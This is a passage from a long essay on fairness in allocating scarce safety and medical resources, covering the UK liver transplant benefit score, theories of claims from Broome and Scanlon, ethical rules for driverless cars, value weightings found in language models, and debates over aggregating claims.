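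The prediction about waiting is open to doubt, though. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, a 2021 technical paper, reports that few patients are still on the list after two years. The agency therefore had little data on the later part of the survival curve, which matters most for people whom the formula expects to survive a long wait. For the next version of the score, its statisticians substituted a curve they had estimated with the help of other registries.

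The records are also biased, because doctors had tended to give livers to the sickest patients, who therefore left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. Treating them like any other patient who left the list would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by reweighting the patients who remained, but this made their estimates less certain.

### Why five years matters

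The two groups have almost the same predicted survival with a transplant because the formula ignores survival beyond five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients live that long. Most patients therefore get nearly the maximum score for survival after the operation. Their ranking depends mainly on how soon they would die without it, so the score mostly measures need, although the agency presented it as a measure of benefit.

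Suppose an older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one, and a younger patient would live 2.4 years without one and 30 years with one. The survival times without a transplant are close to the medians in the Edinburgh data, and the times with one are invented. The table shows how many years of life gained the formula would count for each patient if it stopped counting at different points.

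| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| No limit | 11.3 | 27.6 |

The formula ranks the older patient first if the limit is shorter than 13.7 years, and the younger patient first if it is longer. With a very short limit, the formula is close to a rule that helps whoever is nearest death, while with no limit it becomes a rule that saves the most years of life. Policymakers can move from one rule to the other by changing only the limit, without altering the weight on age or even mentioning it.

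Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order in this example, because both patients would still be alive and each would gain five extra years. Real survival curves fall gradually, so a longer limit would start to help younger patients sooner than the table suggests. Even so, a modest extension might help them less than they hope.

According to Narayanan and colleagues, the designers chose five years because they had no follow-up data beyond that. Barber, Blackwell and colleagues (2006) had already set out to compare the life expectancy of British liver recipients with that of the general population, partly to improve the use of a scarce resource. But there is a reasonable statistical case for not predicting beyond the available data, because a prediction about the next 30 years would have to rely on people who had their operations decades ago, or on guesswork.

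That case explains why the designers chose the five-year cap, but it does not make the consequences fair. In 2015, during the official consultation and three years before the launch, a patient group warned that the cap would understate how much young adults stood to gain, and that people who die younger usually lose more years of life. Narayanan and colleagues note that the designers' 2024 paper discusses the cap without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

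Removing the limit would also be a distributive choice. It would put most 60-year-olds behind most 30-year-olds and lower the priority of anyone with a second illness that shortens life. The arguments for both results are about whose claim is stronger.

### Survival under the scheme

Early results support the scheme. Allen and colleagues found that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplantation did not get worse, though it easily could have under a scheme that gives livers to sicker or older people.

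Results over a longer period are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has ranged from 9% to 14% since. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

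The scheme did much better than the old arrangement in its best year and about the same or slightly worse in its worst. Other changes make the comparison difficult. The agency suspended offers to named patients for more than three months in 2020 because of the pandemic, and some centres later closed temporarily. The move from local lists to a national one also coincided with the move to the new score. A very sick patient in an area with few donors might have gained from a national list even if doctors had kept using UKELD.

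Still, anyone proposing a replacement has to take into account the early fall in deaths. If a new rule favoured younger patients and more people died waiting, its supporters would have to argue that the extra years of life justified those deaths.

### The error with cancer patients

The score's treatment of cancer patients looks more like a mistake. For most of the scheme's first three years, the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the problem in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The formula predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

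Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the separate models for the two groups were responsible, since the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The agency's figures show that the cancer patients in the data behind the original score were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their livers were working better. Their median level of bilirubin, which rises as the liver fails, was 21 against 57, and 96% of them were outpatients, compared with 83% of the others.

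A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarises the replies that *The Lancet* published to the letter. Raj and colleagues answered that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They added that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle objected that MELD, the severity score that the critics preferred, also has difficulties with cancer patients. Raj and colleagues give a reason for making some cancer patients wait, but they do not explain why the formula should predict a longer life when a tumour is added to a patient's record.

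By the time the letter appeared, the agency had revised the score. After a monitoring committee noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting, the agency's Liver Advisory Group agreed in November 2019 to set up a unit to investigate. New estimates took effect in October 2022. Accountability worked here, although the correction came more than four years after the launch.

The unit ran 14 simulations and, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, compared them by deaths, total years of life and the proportion of cases in which a cancer patient ranked first. The third measure is openly about distribution, because judging whether a proportion is too low requires some idea of a reasonable one. The paper lists no similar measure for age.

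In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, the agency began giving zero weight to whether a patient was in hospital, even though this was a statistically significant predictor. A committee can therefore decide to remove a good predictor from the formula, and in principle it could do the same with age.

### What patients asked for in 2025

Patients also had serious complaints about secrecy. Narayanan and colleagues describe a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation into the case of a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a formula would decide her place on the list. Her liver doctors knew little about it, the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it, and she had no way to appeal. She eventually learned how the formula scored people her age from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and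 his team. An official explanation would have spared her a long search but would not have raised her low score.

In April 2025, seven patient organisations sent a joint response to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) sets out their recommendations. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. That September, the charity added further demands in *NLOS*, its response to a draft of the review.

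Some of these demands are structural. The groups wanted independent experts to review the calculation, the agency to present it in a form patients could follow, and the monitoring committee to continue with patients involved. PSC Support also backed a calculator for patients and an immediate right to appeal against their priority. The agency could grant all of these, except perhaps appeals, without changing anyone's place on the list.

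Appeals are a less clear case. A panel can correct a wrong blood result by applying the existing rule properly. But if a young patient argues that the rule gives too little weight to the decades she stands to lose, the panel cannot answer her without a view about how much age should count. A right of appeal guarantees her a hearing but does not provide that view.

In their other demands, which are distributive, the groups asked the agency to reconsider the weight given to age, put more emphasis on years of life beyond the five-year cap and take account of quality of life. One patient waited more than three years for a liver and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except sleep on the sofa. Another had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. The score counts such suffering only if it also makes an early death more likely.

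"Count quality of life" could mean counting how badly people live while they wait, which would move these two patients up the list. It could also mean counting how well people would live after a transplant, which could move disabled patients down, a problem that Narayanan and colleagues identify in similar measures elsewhere. The groups asked for the first, which would be hard to apply because, as PSC Support accepts, doctors lack validated tools for comparing quality of life across different liver diseases.

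PSC Support also wanted local centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, at least until a revised scheme had been shown to be fair. Doctors had used this freedom to help some patients left waiting under the score. The charity defended this approach because of whom it helped, even though outsiders can check a national formula more easily than individual centres' decisions.

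### The official review

The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) describes the review's task as deciding whether to keep or change the scheme. According to PSC Support, the September draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It also recommended that age not enter the score as an "unadjusted variable" and supported appeals and a calculator.

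The switch to need might not help younger patients much by itself, since the existing score already measures mostly need. If the new score still used age to predict who would die soonest, older patients would keep much of their advantage. The recommendation on age therefore matters most to the young, and several rules would fit its wording. If older people die sooner than younger people at the same UKELD, a formula that ignored age would underestimate their risk. The carmaker created the same problem by refusing to estimate the old pedestrian's age.

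The committee had finished its work by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the agency had chosen Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the work of putting the recommendations into practice. Rowe had served on the unit that revised the estimates and had co-written the *Lancet* letter critical of the score.

The published rules had not visibly changed by late 2026. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still relies on the transplant benefit score, and the 2026 paper *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes the score as the method in use. The March 2026 revision of the criteria for joining the waiting list, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), added details of an evaluation of services for severe alcohol-related hepatitis.

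Openness let researchers recalculate the scores and replace a general suspicion about age with precise figures, which patient groups could use as evidence in the review. Greater openness in 2018 would probably have brought the dispute forward by several years. But the patient group that objected in 2015 already understood what the cap would do. It lacked the power to change the rule, and perhaps agreement from others that the rule was unfair. Whether a better process could have produced that agreement is a question about fair procedure.

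Public opinion offers some guidance, but not a formula. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger et al., 2023) reports an online survey of 172 British people, in which 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI in liver allocation. Participants valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than interpretability. They thought urgency, age, years of life gained and quality of life should all affect priority, and most considered gender and social disadvantage irrelevant.

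This was a small pilot survey, but even a large one with the same results would not settle the main dispute. The Transplant Benefit Score already takes account of urgency, age and years of life gained. In the worked example, the older patient's need is more urgent, but the younger patient would gain more total years of life, so anyone who considers both factors relevant still has to decide how much each should count.

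## What gives someone a claim to safety, and how strong it is

Weighing one patient's urgency against another's extra years of life means comparing their claims. Doing that well requires an account of what a claim is and which facts make it stronger. Most of the theory comes from John Broome, who worked out how to treat people fairly when several have a claim to the same good, and T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles people could justify to one another.

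### Claims and other reasons to protect someone

Broome distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from all other reasons to give that person a good. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller gives the examples of children, who have a claim to their parents' attention, and ill people, who have a claim to see a doctor. A hospital has a good reason to vaccinate a nurse before an accountant if she will go on to treat other people, but it doesn't owe her that priority. If she stopped nursing the week before, she could hardly complain about losing her place in the queue.

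Usefulness of this kind is social value, which can conflict with people's claims. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses medical rationing as a case where the two aims sometimes conflict. Counting social value as part of people's claims would hide the conflict without resolving it.

Preferences aren't claims either. Piller imagines someone who needs an onion for dinner. She may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on everyone else in the street. A claim can also exist without a preference, as when an ambulance crew finds someone unconscious. In their 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by describing a claim as an expectation about how the car will treat someone, supported by facts about that person's welfare. The supporting facts are essential because otherwise a passenger could strengthen her claim just by expecting more.

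Rights are closer to claims, but Piller gives two reasons for keeping them apart. First, people often understand a right as directly settling what others may do, whereas a claim is one consideration among several. Second, fairness on Broome's account requires only that people treat equal claims equally, which they can do without satisfying any of them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away would be perfectly fair. Broome agrees that this would still be wrong, because he thinks people have a separate duty to satisfy claims, which sometimes outweighs fairness. He would hold a lottery, which recovers some of the fairness. Like a strict duty to do no harm, an absolute right not to be endangered on the road would fail because it would forbid every manoeuvre in an unavoidable collision.

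*To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* distinguishes a claim's strength from its amount. In the earlier clinic example, the amounts were the 30 doses one patient needed and the 90 another needed. If the first patient would die without the medicine and the second would only recover more slowly, the first has the stronger claim, even though it is for fewer doses.

Scanlon starts from principles instead of goods. On his view an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, each person objects only on their own behalf, and nobody can reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else more. If only the size of the burden mattered, the test would favour B over A in the crash with three manoeuvres, because nobody faces an expected harm above 35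 under B, while the pedestrian faces 60 under A.

But Scanlon also allows objections that don't depend on how much a person loses. A principle that assigns a burden by race imposes the same loss as one that assigns it at random, yet the person who loses under the racist principle has an extra complaint, because the principle fails to respect her status as a person. A claim to safety can therefore concern how a rule selects who bears a burden, as well as how badly they are hurt.

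Scanlon also thinks the relevant reasons are "generic", meaning reasons that people in a certain position generally have. This suits software well, because programmers write rules for pedestrians and passengers years before anyone knows which individuals the rules will affect.

Neither theory includes a way to measure claims. Broome mentions needs, general rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources of claims, and otherwise relies on ordinary judgement. What might make a claim stronger is best considered through a specific case.

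### Harm, need and vulnerability

The size of the harm is the least controversial ground for a claim to safety. If a car must either graze a cyclist's arm or break a pedestrian's back, the pedestrian has the stronger claim. Claims are harder to compare when a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old both face death. Piller points out, about medicine, that the comparison depends on what people have a claim to. The younger person's claim is stronger if it is to a reasonably long life, but the two claims are equal if they are to treatment or, here, to protection from being killed. Developers who write software that scores every death as 100 have chosen the second view, probably without anyone noticing.

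The person who is already worst off may not be the one with the most to lose. Hospitals usually treat the sickest first. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) quotes American guidance for the aftermath of a nuclear detonation, under which staff may have to switch to treating those "most likely to survive". It also describes New York's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in an influenza pandemic, whose stated goal was to save the most lives. Treating those most likely to survive and saving the most lives can require different choices, for example in a hypothetical case with three patients and one ventilator.

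| Patient | Survival without it | Survival with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Y | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Z | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

Of the three patients, X is the sickest, Y's chance of survival would rise the most with the ventilator, and Z is the most likely to survive but needs it least. Anyone who picks X over Y must think that being badly off strengthens a claim by itself, enough to make up for X gaining only half as much as Y. That view isn't absurd, and many doctors seem to act on it in normal times.

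Giving priority to people who are already worse off is harder to defend in a car. If two pedestrians each face a broken leg and one of them already lives with constant pain, her past bad luck may well give her a stronger claim. But a car has no decent way to find out about it, and a welfare system is better placed to compensate her. Who counts as worse off also depends on the period considered. In the liver dispute, the older patient was worse off at the time because death was closer, while the younger patient was worse off over a whole life, having lived fewer years.

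Vulnerability covers both fragility, such as brittle bones, and exposure, such as having no car body around you. It matters mostly because it increases harm. The same impact hurts a frail person more, so a good estimate of harm already includes the effect of her frailty, and giving her claim extra weight for vulnerability would count that effect twice.

The estimates may not be good, though. Evans and colleagues multiply a person's change in speed during the crash by a constant meant to capture vulnerability, and they admit that the constant is an approximation. In their worked example, a pedestrian struck at 14.1 metres per second scores a harm of 15.7, and passengers whose car hits a wall at 14.2 score 15.8. The pedestrian has no seat belt, airbag or bonnet for protection, so such similar scores look wrong. If a car used these numbers, the need to correct this error would be a better reason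 than sympathy for giving people on foot a separate weight.

Evans and colleagues take a more awkward case from Noah Goodall. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider without one would be hurt more, so comparing the harms gives a reason to hit the rider with the helmet. But this would make careful riders the preferred targets and give everyone a little less reason to wear a helmet. Hitting the rider without a helmet instead looks like punishing them for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets, even though helmets plainly affect the strength of each rider's claim. Scanlon's approach can explain why, because people can object to a general principle that would make them targets for taking precautions.

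### Responsibility and consent

Suppose the pedestrian in the three-manoeuvre crash had run into fast traffic, while the cyclist was riding lawfully. Many people would think the pedestrian's objection to manoeuvre A weaker, though her expected harm is still 60. One explanation is that careless people forfeit some of their claim. Scanlon rejects this and holds that what matters is whether someone had a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm.

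The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his view with a city that has to move hazardous waste. Officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but one resident climbs over out of curiosity and damages her lungs. The city doesn't owe her compensation, because it did enough to let her avoid the danger. The same reasoning applies to someone who misses a play because they forgot to collect their ticket on time, even though they never chose to miss it.

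In a variant, the officials could move the waste in secret. Fewer people would get hurt, but none of them would have had a chance to protect themselves. Most people still prefer the warnings, even though more people would be hurt. Critics reply that a chance to choose has no value for the curious resident, who would have been safer under secrecy. Scanlon's defenders appeal to generic reasons, which are reasons people in general have, to want control over the risks they face and to object to officials who hide those risks.

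The difference between the two explanations matters in practice for road safety. If the strength of a claim depends on fault, the car needs to judge the pedestrian, but if it depends on opportunity, the presence of a nearby crossing matters more. A person who runs across a road with a footbridge overhead has a weaker complaint than one whose nearest crossing is a kilometre away, though a small child may have had no real opportunity in either place. A town could assess people's opportunities to cross safely in advance, street by street, but a car can't do much about them in half a second. Even a reckless mistake hardly seems to cancel someone's claim not to be killed.

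One part of this ground is easier to apply. In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues propose that a car shouldn't endanger road users who had nothing to do with the situation, for example by following a strict ban on driving onto the pavement. People there may not know of any danger, and they did nothing to put themselves in it.

Consent concerns whether someone accepted a risk, not whether they caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path. He never flies, wants nothing to do with modern life, and wasn't consulted about the route. Falling debris kills him. An airline passenger that day faced a similar danger, but she had bought a ticket and benefited from the flight. Jeb seems to have the stronger complaint.

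Passengers in driverless cars are more like the ticket holder, and some pedestrians are more like Jeb. It is less clear how much a passenger has agreed to. Someone who gets into a taxi accepts the ordinary hazards of traffic, but perhaps not the risk of being the person the car selects for harm in a crash. Consent also depends on information, so a company that has hidden the limits of its software can't treat boarding as acceptance of them. Transparency can therefore change the strength of a claim, which gives structural ethics a modest part in the distributive question. But even full disclosure wouldn't determine how much weaker an informed passenger's claim becomes.

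### The case for and against passenger priority

The most disputed ground for a claim to safety is a special tie. A passenger may feel that her car should look after her first because she owns it or hired it. In the 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues suggest that people see the car as acting on their behalf, and ordinary morality lets people show some partiality to themselves and their families. People don't usually condemn a driver for saving her own child instead of a stranger when both are in equal danger. A car that gave its passenger no such preference might strike her as what the philosopher Derek Leben calls a "morally superior robot villain". Evans and colleagues treat being the passenger as one relevant fact among others.

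Another argument for passenger priority is that if people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, driverless cars will spread more slowly, and whatever lives they would have saved will be lost. This could be an excellent reason to put passengers first, but it doesn't give the passenger a claim, because it is about benefits to other people, like the reason for vaccinating the nurse. It also depends on forecasts about the market and on the cars being safer.

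Most of the other grounds count against giving the passenger priority. She chose the trip and benefits from it, she sits inside a structure designed to protect her, and her journey is part of the reason there is any danger. The 2023 chapter itself describes harm to others as an external effect of pursuing the user's safety. People who accept that description would normally expect the user to bear more of the burden.

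The comparison with a frightened driver is also weaker than it looks. We make allowances for someone who protects herself in an emergency, but a manufacturer writing a rule is in no danger, and its position is closer to that of a hospital allocating kidneys. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, gives the example of a patient with friends at the hospital. If need alone grounds a claim to a kidney, those friendships are irrelevant. Castro allows that special relationships might matter in other settings, and a contract of carriage may be one, since the company does owe its customer something. But two parties can't reduce what they owe a third, such as the cyclist, by making an agreement with each other.

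On balance, this supports at most a small priority for the passenger. If she and a cyclist each face a harm of 40, her tie to the car could reasonably decide who is protected. Multiplying her harm by 1.2 would also protect her when she faces 35 and the cyclist 40, since 35 × 1.2 is 42. Multiplying it by 3 would protect her even when she faces 14 and the cyclist 40, and it is hard to imagine how the company could justify that to the cyclist.

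"Passenger" is also a rough category. A child in the back seat didn't choose the journey and can't consent to its risks, so the arguments against giving passengers priority mostly don't apply to her.

### How Ethical Valence Theory decides

In Ethical Valence Theory, proposed by Evans and colleagues, every road user has a claim to safety that gets stronger as the threatened injury gets worse. Each road user also has a valence, which is a weight for public acceptability. A profile then determines how the car should decide between competing claims.

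The 2020 paper offers a possible ranking by valence, based on age and type of road user. Young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young people in vehicles, old people in vehicles, adult pedestrians, and finally adults in vehicles. "Young" means up to 18 and "old" means 65 or over.

It also defines two profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the car's own passengers don't face a severe risk. Threshold egoism protects the passengers, as long as nobody with a higher valence faces a severe risk. Severity depends on the change in speed, with a limit of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal collision between vehicles. The paper also uses the 7.78 limit for hitting a wall.

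In the worked example, a car carrying two adults and a young person is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). It can hit an oncoming Citroën, a young pedestrian or a wall. The table below gives the expected harms. In some rows, people the car isn't steering towards have figures above zero because a manoeuvre can go wrong.

| The car steers towards | Its passengers | People in the Citroën | Pedestrian |
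|---|---|---|---|
| The Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| The pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| The wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

Under risk-averse altruism, the car hits the pedestrian. Both ways of sparing her would expose the passengers to a severe impact, so the profile's exception gives the passengers priority. Under threshold egoism, the car hits the wall because the pedestrian has a higher valence and would otherwise face a severe risk. At half the speed, neither hitting the pedestrian nor hitting the wall would be severe, so the car hits the wall under risk-averse altruism and the pedestrian under threshold egoism.

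| Profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

The altruistic car runs over a young person in the serious crash but protects a young person in the minor one. The profiles' names describe what the cars do only in minor crashes, because each profile has an exception that applies when lives are at stake. A buyer who chose "altruism" from a menu could easily get the opposite of what she wanted.

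Apart from the severity limit, the profiles also make little use of how large the harms are. In the fast crash, the passengers' harm from hitting the wall (12.64) and the pedestrian's harm (12.57) are nearly equal, so it is reasonable to let another consideration decide. But neither profile requires the harms to be close before another consideration decides. Risk-averse altruism would protect a child from a bruise rather than an adult pedestrian from a broken leg, if the passengers were safe either way.

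Some versions in the 2023 chapter avoid this by multiplying each person's harm by a valence weight. With a weight of 1.5 for children, a child facing a harm of 40 counts as 60 and so outranks an adult facing 50, but a child facing 10 does not. This is better, but the ranking now depends on how the weight is chosen.

### The objection that valences measure popularity

If the weights come from public opinion, a critic can object that the theory treats popularity as moral importance. People may be fond of children and cold towards the homeless, and a popular person would then be safer on the road than an unpopular one. In Broome's terms, being liked doesn't create a duty that anyone owes you.

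Evans and colleagues anticipated this in their 2023 chapter. They warn against confusing valences with social bias, and say the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom driverless cars should spare, arguably treated people according to their popularity. Valences are supposed to add relevant considerations that an estimate of physical harm leaves out, such as vulnerability, fairness and liability. They sway the decision when considering harm alone would lead to one the public can't accept.

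The reply describes a good use of valences, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The 2020 ranking was itself based on Moral Machine findings that Western societies prefer to spare the young and vulnerable. According to that paper, no specific criteria ought to inform a valence, and professions and socio-economic levels are among the possibilities. It also allows for some cultures esteeming the old while others would more readily sacrifice them, with local valences differing accordingly. A 70-year-old could then lose protection by crossing a border, even though she would be just as vulnerable to injury on the other side.

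Vulnerability, fairness and liability are already grounds for claims. If a valence stands in for one of them, that ground is what matters morally, and it would be clearer to put it in the claim. If the valence stands for anything else, the popularity objection applies. Evans and colleagues recognize the first problem in the case of age, which can affect both how badly a crash would injure someone and how much the public wants to protect them. They recommend designing surveys carefully to keep the two effects separate.

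The reply still makes a fair practical point. Designers don't have an agreed list of grounds, and public reactions are evidence of what they have missed. If thousands of people find a rule outrageous, they may well be responding to a claim that nobody has put into words. That would justify using surveys to look for grounds, but not to set their weights. Evans and colleagues themselves ask what should happen if the data threatened to undermine human rights, and leave the question open.

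### Features that German rules exclude

In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. Evans and colleagues, who quote the rule, think it would leave only circumstantial categories, such as cyclist and pedestrian. Their six-level ranking would shrink to two levels, people on foot and people in vehicles. They concede that the theory discriminates between road users in ways that are wrong under such doctrines.

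The commission's rules were advice to the government. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act made a narrower version binding on vehicles that operate without a human driver in defined areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must be designed to prevent and reduce harm, and must put human life above other interests such as property. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The statute does not repeat the commission's list of examples. Its rule on personal characteristics concerns danger to life, so a choice between two minor injuries seems to fall outside it.

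There are good reasons for the ban on choosing whom to protect by features such as sex or age. Choosing this way would imply that some people matter less, and Scanlon's view allows the same complaint against assigning burdens by race. Cars also misclassify people, and a list of permitted features would lead to lobbying over each one.

However, it has a drawback that may fall on people who need protection. The commission's phrase "physical constitution" appears to cover the brittle bones of the old pedestrian, who lost protection once the car stopped estimating her age. The statute may be more permissive, because predicting how badly a crash would hurt someone is arguably different from giving that person's life a different weight, but an engineer would be wise to ask a lawyer before using age to make that prediction.

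Neither rule clearly settles whether passengers have priority. Sitting in the car is a circumstance, not a personal characteristic, so a ban on using personal characteristics doesn't obviously cover it. Total-harm rules and maximin are also still allowed if they ignore who the people are. German law rules out some grounds for ranking claims but leaves the ranking of the rest to others.

### Weightings that language models have learned

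Engineers know when they are writing a rule for a car, but large language models, which learn from text, can end up with a consistent way of ranking people that nobody wrote. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 looked for such rankings.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports perhaps the best-known result. The researchers gave models a long series of forced choices between outcomes, including different numbers of lives saved in different countries. From the answers they estimated how much value a model's choices implied for *N* lives in a country, and fitted a curve:

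U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* vary by country. The number of American lives that balances one Japanese life is then the *N* at which the American curve reaches the Japanese value for a single life. Since ln 1 is 0, that value is just *b* for Japan, and

*N* = exp((*b*_Japan − *b*_US) / *a*_US)

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the answer was roughly 10. Its choices ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Its answer to a direct question might be that it doesn't favour any country.

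The number needs some caution because it summarises choices about hypothetical outcomes, and GPT-4o wasn't allocating anything. The curve also has the strange implication that going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10. And the model is old by the standards of late 2026. Still, none of the grounds considered above justifies weighting lives by nationality, and a designer who relied on the model's denial would have missed this weighting.

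Organ allocation gives a closer parallel. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants, and repeated the set 60 times for each model. Nine of the pairs differed in only one respect. Castro recommends a similar test for fairness, which is to check whether the decision would change if one feature of a person were different.

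Like most human respondents, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched human choices less closely on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. About 17% of human choices went to the less popular patient in a pair, compared with about 6% at most for the models whose figures the study lists. The models rarely chose a coin toss when the researchers offered one.

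A year later, three of the same researchers got a very different result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested 12 models on cases where two patients needed the same kidney and one of them had smoked, taken drugs, drunk heavily or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility at 4.42 on average and the models at 4.43. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate it at random. Letting the models reason at length before answering brought their judgements of responsibility closer to people's, but if anything made random allocation more common.

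The models also reduced the responsibility they assigned to a patient more sharply than people did when the patient had no access to information about the risks. This is close to Scanlon's emphasis on opportunity. The gap between models and people isn't necessarily a fault in the models, since there is a respectable case for not letting past drinking decide who gets an organ. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found something similar in another setting, where models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to patients.

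The two kidney studies used different models and asked different questions. The earlier one mostly forced a choice between the patients, while the later one drew attention to blame and offered a random draw, so it is hard to say how far the models changed. Either explanation would be a problem in practice, because a heavy drinker's chance of a kidney could depend on which version of the software the hospital had installed or on how somebody had worded the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), another test on hypothetical patients, explicitly declines to endorse the use of such models for real decisions. A hospital that used one anyway, without giving it a rule, would still be allocating organs by some rule, but would have to test its own system to find out what that rule was.

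## Whether many weaker claims can outweigh one stronger claim

When two people compete for one kidney, knowing whose claim is stronger is usually enough to decide between them. Choices involving groups are harder, because anyone writing a rule for crashes or hospital budgets also has to decide whether several people's weaker claims can together outweigh one person's stronger claim. Philosophers call combining claims in this way aggregation, and the modern debate about it began with an argument for rejecting it entirely.

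### Taurek's case for tossing a coin

In John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), one person needs the whole supply of a scarce drug to survive, while five others each need only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek thought this was not required, and would have tossed a coin to give all six the same chance.

His main reason was that a loss is always a loss to somebody. If five people die, none of them loses more than one life, and a hundred people's mild headaches don't give anyone a migraine. He accepted that the value of objects to their owner adds up, so someone who can rescue either one painting or five equally good ones from a fire should rescue the five. But he thought that concern for people is concern for what each of them stands to lose.

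Taurek also argued from the position of the person who needs the whole supply of the drug. If he owns it, he may surely keep it. But if five deaths were worse than one in a way that bound everyone, he would have to give it up. This argument is weaker, because morality can let people favour themselves without letting a stranger, such as a carmaker, favour them.

*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. This could happen as follows. Suppose a rescuer is about to save Ben and Cara. If it makes no difference whether she saves them or Ann, she can switch to Ann. If it makes no difference whether she saves Ann or Ben, she can switch again, to Ben alone. Cara now dies, and nobody has gained anything. A follower of Taurek could refuse one of the switches, but would have to explain which one and why.

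### Comparing people in pairs

Thomas Nagel looked for a kind of impartiality that doesn't merge people into a single total. Steuwer explains in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that Nagel's impartial person takes up each standpoint separately and looks for a choice everyone could accept. In practice this leads to pairwise comparison, which weighs each person's claim against each competing claim, one pair at a time, and satisfies the strongest.

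Suppose that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, and one to be saved from paraplegia 60. A rescuer can save either one person from death or a thousand from paraplegia. If the rescuer compares the claims one pair at a time, the dying person's claim is stronger in every pair. Pairwise comparison therefore favors saving that person, which is hard to believe, and a billion cases of paraplegia wouldn't change the result. It also gives no reason to save five lives over one, since every pair is a tie.

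T. M. Scanlon tried to solve the second problem without adding up claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Ben and Cara. If only Ann and Ben were in danger, their claims would tie. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie when Cara is also in danger, Cara can object on her own behalf that her life has made no difference. So the rescuer should save Ben and Cara. In Frances Kamm's version, Ann's and Ben's claims balance each other, and Cara's claim breaks the tie. Steuwer compares this to finding the larger of two sets by pairing off their members. An usher can tell that a theatre has more people than seats by asking everyone to sit down, without counting either.

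Both versions have a gap. Michael Otsuka pointed out that Cara could make a difference in another way, for instance by improving her side's odds in a weighted lottery. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, identifies the hidden assumption as what voting theorists call positive responsiveness, on which any addition to one side breaks a tie. This isn't true of all ties, since someone torn between two careers may still be torn when one offers another £10 a year. Muñoz concludes that the idea of treating people as equals supports neither side in the argument about numbers.

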